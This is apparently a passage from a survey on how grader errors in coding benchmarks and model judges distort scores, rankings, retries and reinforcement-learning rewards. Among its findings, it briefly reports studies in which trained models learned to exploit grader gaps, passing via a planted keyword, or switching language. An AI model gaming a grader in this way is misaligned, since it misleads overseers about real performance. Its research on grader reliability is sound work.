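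Training used only easy comparisons, in which the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. On similar comparisons, the best judge scored 88.0%. It scored 83.7% on programs by stronger models, and about the same after edits designed to make wrong programs look better and correct ones worse. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests, its accuracy fell to 66.8%. This is the most relevant result for an audit, because a weak test suite also tends to pass almost-correct work. These comparisons are still easier than grading a single submission, because one of the programs is guaranteed to be correct.

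### Can a judge measure a test suite's errors?

The main objection to auditing tests with a model is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the submission. Suppose both are based on the same misreading of the task. If the tests pass the submission, the judge also marks it correct, and the audit misses a false positive. If the tests correctly fail it, the judge still marks it correct, and the audit wrongly records a test error. Repeating the judgement won't reveal the problem if the judge misreads the task the same way each time.

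A judge of ordinary strictness also distorts an audit by flagging correct code. Suppose a suite passes 1,000 submissions, including 100 wrong ones. A judge with the explain-and-fix error rates in Farrag's main results would flag 99 of the wrong submissions and 144 of the correct ones, so the audit would put the share of wrong passes at 24% instead of 10%. With error rates based on the corrected labels, the same judge would flag about 152 submissions, or 15%.

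Both problems could affect Datacurve's larger figure, the 24% of trials in which the tests failed correct work. A judge that rejects too much correct code would make that figure too low, while shared misreadings would make it too high.

**Checking a sample by hand.** People can grade some of the same submissions to estimate the judge's error rates, and the auditor can use those estimates to correct the result. The estimates apply only to that judge and similar material, and small samples make them imprecise. For example, the judge in *Idea First, Code Later* agreed with the expert on 18 of 22 plans (82%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 95%.

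Which verdicts people check also matters. Mahmud used model judges to find explanations that blamed a nonexistent defect, and a person confirmed 48 of the 50 they flagged. The flags were usually right, but this check doesn't measure how many false explanations the judges missed. Human reviewers may also misread a task in the same way, especially when its description is ambiguous.

When a test suite has passed incorrect code, asking the judge for an input that makes the code fail is the best answer to the objection that the judge may share the submitting model's habits. Such an input shows that the code is wrong even if the judge does share them, provided the expected result is correct. One of the stronger MBPP reference solutions had the same defect as the program it was supposed to check, so comparing the two would have shown no difference.

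Counterexamples give only a lower bound on a suite's false positives, since the search will miss some faults. They also can't show that a failed submission was correct. To establish a false negative, an auditor has to show that the failing test requires something the task doesn't, and that the submission has no other fault.

When models from different companies agree, their verdict is less likely to reflect one model's quirks. SWE-ABS relies on this idea when it takes a vote of three models. But different models can still make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of Mahmud's best judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would be right about 99.5% of the time. The best three-model vote, chosen after the results were known, was right 98.2% of the time, so it made more than three times as many errors. When Mahmud chose the three models without using the modules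 they were scored on, the vote was right 97.4% of the time, no better than the best single judge.

A unanimous verdict from model judges can be right when a test is wrong, but it can also be wrong. All 12 of Mahmud's models accepted a circuit module that had failed its test, and the simulator turned out to have caused the failure. All six of Farrag's judges, given the longer prompt, accepted a defective Java program. Farrag found the defect only by trying an input that had already broken another program.

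## What grader errors do to scores, rankings and training

The effect of a grader's errors on a score can be calculated from its measured error rate, using the same simple arithmetic for test suites, state checks and model judges.

### Correcting a score

The observed score, *q*, depends on the true share of correct submissions, *p*, and on the grader's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

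*q* = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

Subtracting FPR from both sides leaves *q* − FPR = *p* × (TPR − FPR), and therefore

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The correction requires TPR to be higher than FPR, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as doing better than random guessing. If the two rates are equal, the grader passes correct and wrong work equally often, so its score contains no information about *p*.

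Suppose a grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 15%, and it scores two models at 70% and 74%. The first model's corrected score is (0.70 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 73.3%, and the second's is 78.7%. The gap grows from 4 points to 5.3 because this grader shrinks every difference to three-quarters of its true size. Its expected scores range from 15% for a model that is always wrong to 90% for one that is always right, so it overstates true scores below 60% and understates those above. A model with an observed score of 93% would have a corrected score of 104%. On a large benchmark, such an impossible result would suggest that the measured error rates don't apply to that model.

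### How uncertain rates widen the interval

TPR and FPR are themselves estimates from a sample of labelled submissions. Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. For *n* graded tasks, *m*₁ submissions labelled correct and *m*₀ labelled wrong, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀] / (TPR − FPR)².

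For the model with an observed score of 74%, on a benchmark of 500 tasks, the formula gives these 95% intervals:

| Score | Interval |
|---|---|
| Observed, with no correction | 74.0% ± 3.8 points |
| Corrected, if both rates are known exactly | 78.7% ± 5.1 points |
| Corrected, with rates from 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions | 78.7% ± 8.3 points |

The first interval is the narrowest, but it is built around the wrong number. Even with unlimited tasks, the last interval would be ±6.5 points, and only more labels could narrow it further.

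Some labels reduce uncertainty more than others. When most submissions are correct, uncertainty in TPR matters most, so Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between correct and wrong submissions. In this example, labelling 150 correct and 50 wrong submissions would give ±7.7 points for the same total number of labels.

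Scores from weak graders are especially hard to correct because the formula divides by TPR − FPR. If that difference were 0.25 instead of 0.75 and the numerator stayed the same, the interval would be three times as wide.

### When the better model gets the lower score

If two models share the same error rates, the correction stretches the gap between them but can't change their order. The order can change when the rates differ. In this example, the TPR is 90% for both models:

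| Model | True score | FPR | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 64.0% |
| B | 65% | 5% | 60.3% |

Wrong submissions that the grader accepts add 10 points to A's score and fewer than 2 to B's. Correcting both scores with an average false positive rate of 15% gives 65.3% for A and 60.3% for B, which widens A's false lead from under 4 points to 5.

A grader's error rate can vary widely with the model it grades. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that HumanEval's original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the false-positive rate rose almost in step with accuracy. When the better model also has the higher false-positive rate, the errors can exaggerate its lead instead of reversing it. Errors are more likely to reverse the ranking of models that are similar in strength but make different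 kinds of mistakes.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, documents a reversal outside coding. A model judge graded answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but most methods put it behind:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
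| Correction with the same rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction divided the false gap by about 0.38, which nearly tripled it. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident error, but dividing by 0.09 made the interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in a labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. It put the right model ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value.

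Fiedler therefore advises measuring TPR − FPR separately for each model before sharing a correction between them, which requires much of the labeling that sharing would save. Better graders don't always change rankings. The strengthened tests of SWE-ABS moved the top agent to fifth place, but the repairs in DeepSWE v1.1 left the order nearly unchanged.

### Faults that affect every model

A grader fault that fails every model on the same task lowers their scores without changing their order, so a plausible ranking doesn't rule out such a fault. Liu and colleagues found many faults of this kind in ReviveBench, their September 2026 benchmark of software revival and reconstruction. Of the 28 faults they logged, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work.

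The researchers solved every case by the method the task prescribed and found four tolerances that were too tight for that method to meet. Running the reference solution through the grader had not revealed these errors, because the reference and the grading formulas could share the same assumptions.

In one task, three models produced the same foreign-currency figures, which differed from the reference. The reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another task, three models wrote identical logs for an industrial controller, each one step earlier than the reference log, which contradicted a worked example in its own specification.

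Repeated failures by a single model can also point to a grader fault. Claude Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 on a drawing program at all five settings for reasoning effort, failing the same two operations each time. Both failures were grader faults, and after they were fixed the model scored 31 at every setting.

When several models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, the reference is worth checking, but the models may still be wrong. In one case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from a correct reference. The software that generated the reference answer had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, and the grading software had not.

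**Checking what a pass requires.** One of the two false positives was the fluid-dynamics program that reported its own error as zero. The other came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases. There were 13 circuit designs, so a submission could earn full marks by passing 12, even when the grader had proved the other one wrong. A percentage threshold makes sense for approximate numbers, but not when the grader can prove an error.

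The ratio of 24 to two doesn't establish that graders mostly err by rejecting correct work. Two of the researchers' main methods start from overly strict thresholds or from answers the grader rejected, so they are much better at finding false negatives than false positives. The 28 cases are also faults in grading programs rather than wrong verdicts, and one fault can affect every submission to a task.

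### Why retrying has a limit

Many systems let a model retry until the grader passes an answer. Suppose 20% of attempts at a task are correct, and the grader again has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 15%. Then 18% of attempts are correct and pass, and 12% are wrong and pass, so only 60% of passed answers are correct. Retrying makes it more likely that some answer passes, but it can't improve that share, because every attempt has the same chances as the last.

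| Attempts allowed | Something passes | The passed answer is correct | Correct answer with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18% | 20% |
| 5 | 83% | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 97% | 58% | 89% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60% | 99% |

The last two columns are shares of all tasks of this kind, including those on which no attempt passes. If the FPR were zero, false negatives would only make extra attempts necessary, and the success rate would still approach 100%. False positives also inflate scores that count a task as solved when any attempt passes. On a task the model never solves, this grader would pass at least one of five attempts 56% of the time.

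Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that no number of retries could bring several weaker models up to GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy at writing code. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the grader and the much larger EvalPlus suites to decide which programs were correct. Even the weaker models' programs that passed the grader were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

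They also penalized wrong answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer that passed lost a set number of points, and no answer scored zero. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the attempts themselves were not penalized. This is because models solve easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries go mostly to hard ones. If only 2% of attempts at a task are correct, only about 11% of the answers passed by the grader in the example above are correct. Without the penalty, extra attempts never lower the expected number of correct answers, although the gains soon become tiny.

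Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have more false positives, whereas Iyengar found that stronger models have a higher false positive rate (FPR). These results can both be true because they measure different things, although Iyengar presents the second as a replication of the first. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of *wrong* programs that pass. Suppose every correct program passes. If a model is right 10% of the time and has an FPR of 2%, 15% of its passing programs are wrong. If a model is right 85% of the time and has an FPR of 30%, 5% of its passing programs are wrong.

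Iyengar also worked out that a majority vote among judges raises the limit only if it lowers the ratio of FPR to TPR. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using nine judge calls instead of one cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and slightly raised the share of correct answers accepted. With 64 attempts per question, this added 4.8 points to the success rate. On a set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and the extra calls made almost no difference.

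A strict grader can lower an agent's success rate when the agent gets only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, one coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues with a single attempt. When a model judge had to approve each patch first, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had nothing else to submit.

### Random errors in training

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times and a grader gives every attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. With a perfect grader, correct attempts get 1 and wrong ones get 0. With an imperfect grader, correct attempts average the true positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones average the false positive rate (FPR). The difference therefore shrinks from 1 to TPR − FPR, which is 0.75 for rates of 90% and 15%.

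Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, state the assumptions behind this result. The chance of an error must depend only on whether the attempt is correct, not on its wording or format. The factor is exact if training only subtracts the group's average reward. Some methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the factor. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning as long as TPR − FPR is above zero. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse because wrong attempts receive higher rewards on average than correct ones.

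Some experiments fit this well. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, which leaves a factor of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the factor was then 0.4. The two kinds of error can also have different effects at the same factor. In a coding experiment with a factor of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

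Results from Qwen models need particular caution. Random rewards, which have a factor of zero, raised the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the questions. Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

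### When almost everything passes

Weak tests can also remove the signal by passing nearly everything. If all the attempts in a group pass, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, a paper from the AAAI 2026 conference, observed this when they trained a coding model on KodCode, a synthetic dataset with weak tests. The average reward quickly approached 1. These are the model's average scores on three coding benchmarks:

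| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% |
| 10,000 random KodCode problems | 56.7% |
| 10,000 problems, without the easiest and least tested | 57.7% |
| Filtered problems with tests from Themis | 58.8% |

The filtering removed easy problems as well as poorly tested ones, and easy problems push rewards towards 1 even with perfect tests. The last two rows therefore give a better estimate of the tests' own effect, which is about one point.

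Like the contest pipelines described earlier, Themis has a language model write a validator and an input generator. On the TACO dataset, its best tests rejected 95.6% of wrong programs written by models, compared with 89.3% for the original tests. About 20 tests per problem caught 94.7%. Ye and colleagues did not report how many correct programs the new tests rejected.

Four models trained on TACO with the new tests scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than the same models trained with the original tests. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, this range uses 53.9%, the average of its three benchmark scores, because the published average of 56.7% doesn't match those scores and would make the gain 4 points. Training with the CodeContests+ tests produced a similar gain of 1.5 points.

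### Systematic errors in training

A systematic error recurs whenever a submission has a certain property, so it doesn't average out. Suppose the tests for a median function use only sorted lists. Every attempt that doesn't sort the list but is otherwise correct earns the full reward. If a group contains both these attempts and fully correct ones, they all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the correct ones. If the only attempts that pass are those that don't sort, training reinforces the mistake.

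Models can learn to exploit systematic gaps in a grader. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarize, trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a grader that wrongly passed answers containing a certain keyword. After training, the model answered 0.6% of the tasks correctly, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean grader. Systematic false negatives can also teach irrelevant habits. A model whose grader rejected answers in English learned to answer in Chinese.

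Those researchers planted the errors, but Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of errors already in a widely used test suite. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks, five times with the original tests and five times with EvalPlus's extra tests (about 105 per task).

The weaker original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points compared with the extra tests, but the models trained on them were not measurably less able. On tasks outside the training set, the models trained with the extra tests were 0.20 points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points.

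In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing attempt, every attempt that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. But the share of the reward going to such attempts did not grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the most affected task, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the model had not settled on one faulty solution. The experiment covered only 400 training steps, and the two other models that Zhang tested were also small, so longer training or a stronger model could give a different result.

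Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that 1,342 of them (48%) were really wrong. The others failed because of faulty extra tests, illegal inputs, differences in convention or time limits. Treating every failure on the extra tests as a false positive would have roughly doubled the number of false positives.

A check before training predicted where false positives would occur. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each task 16 times and flagged the tasks on which some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of these false positives.
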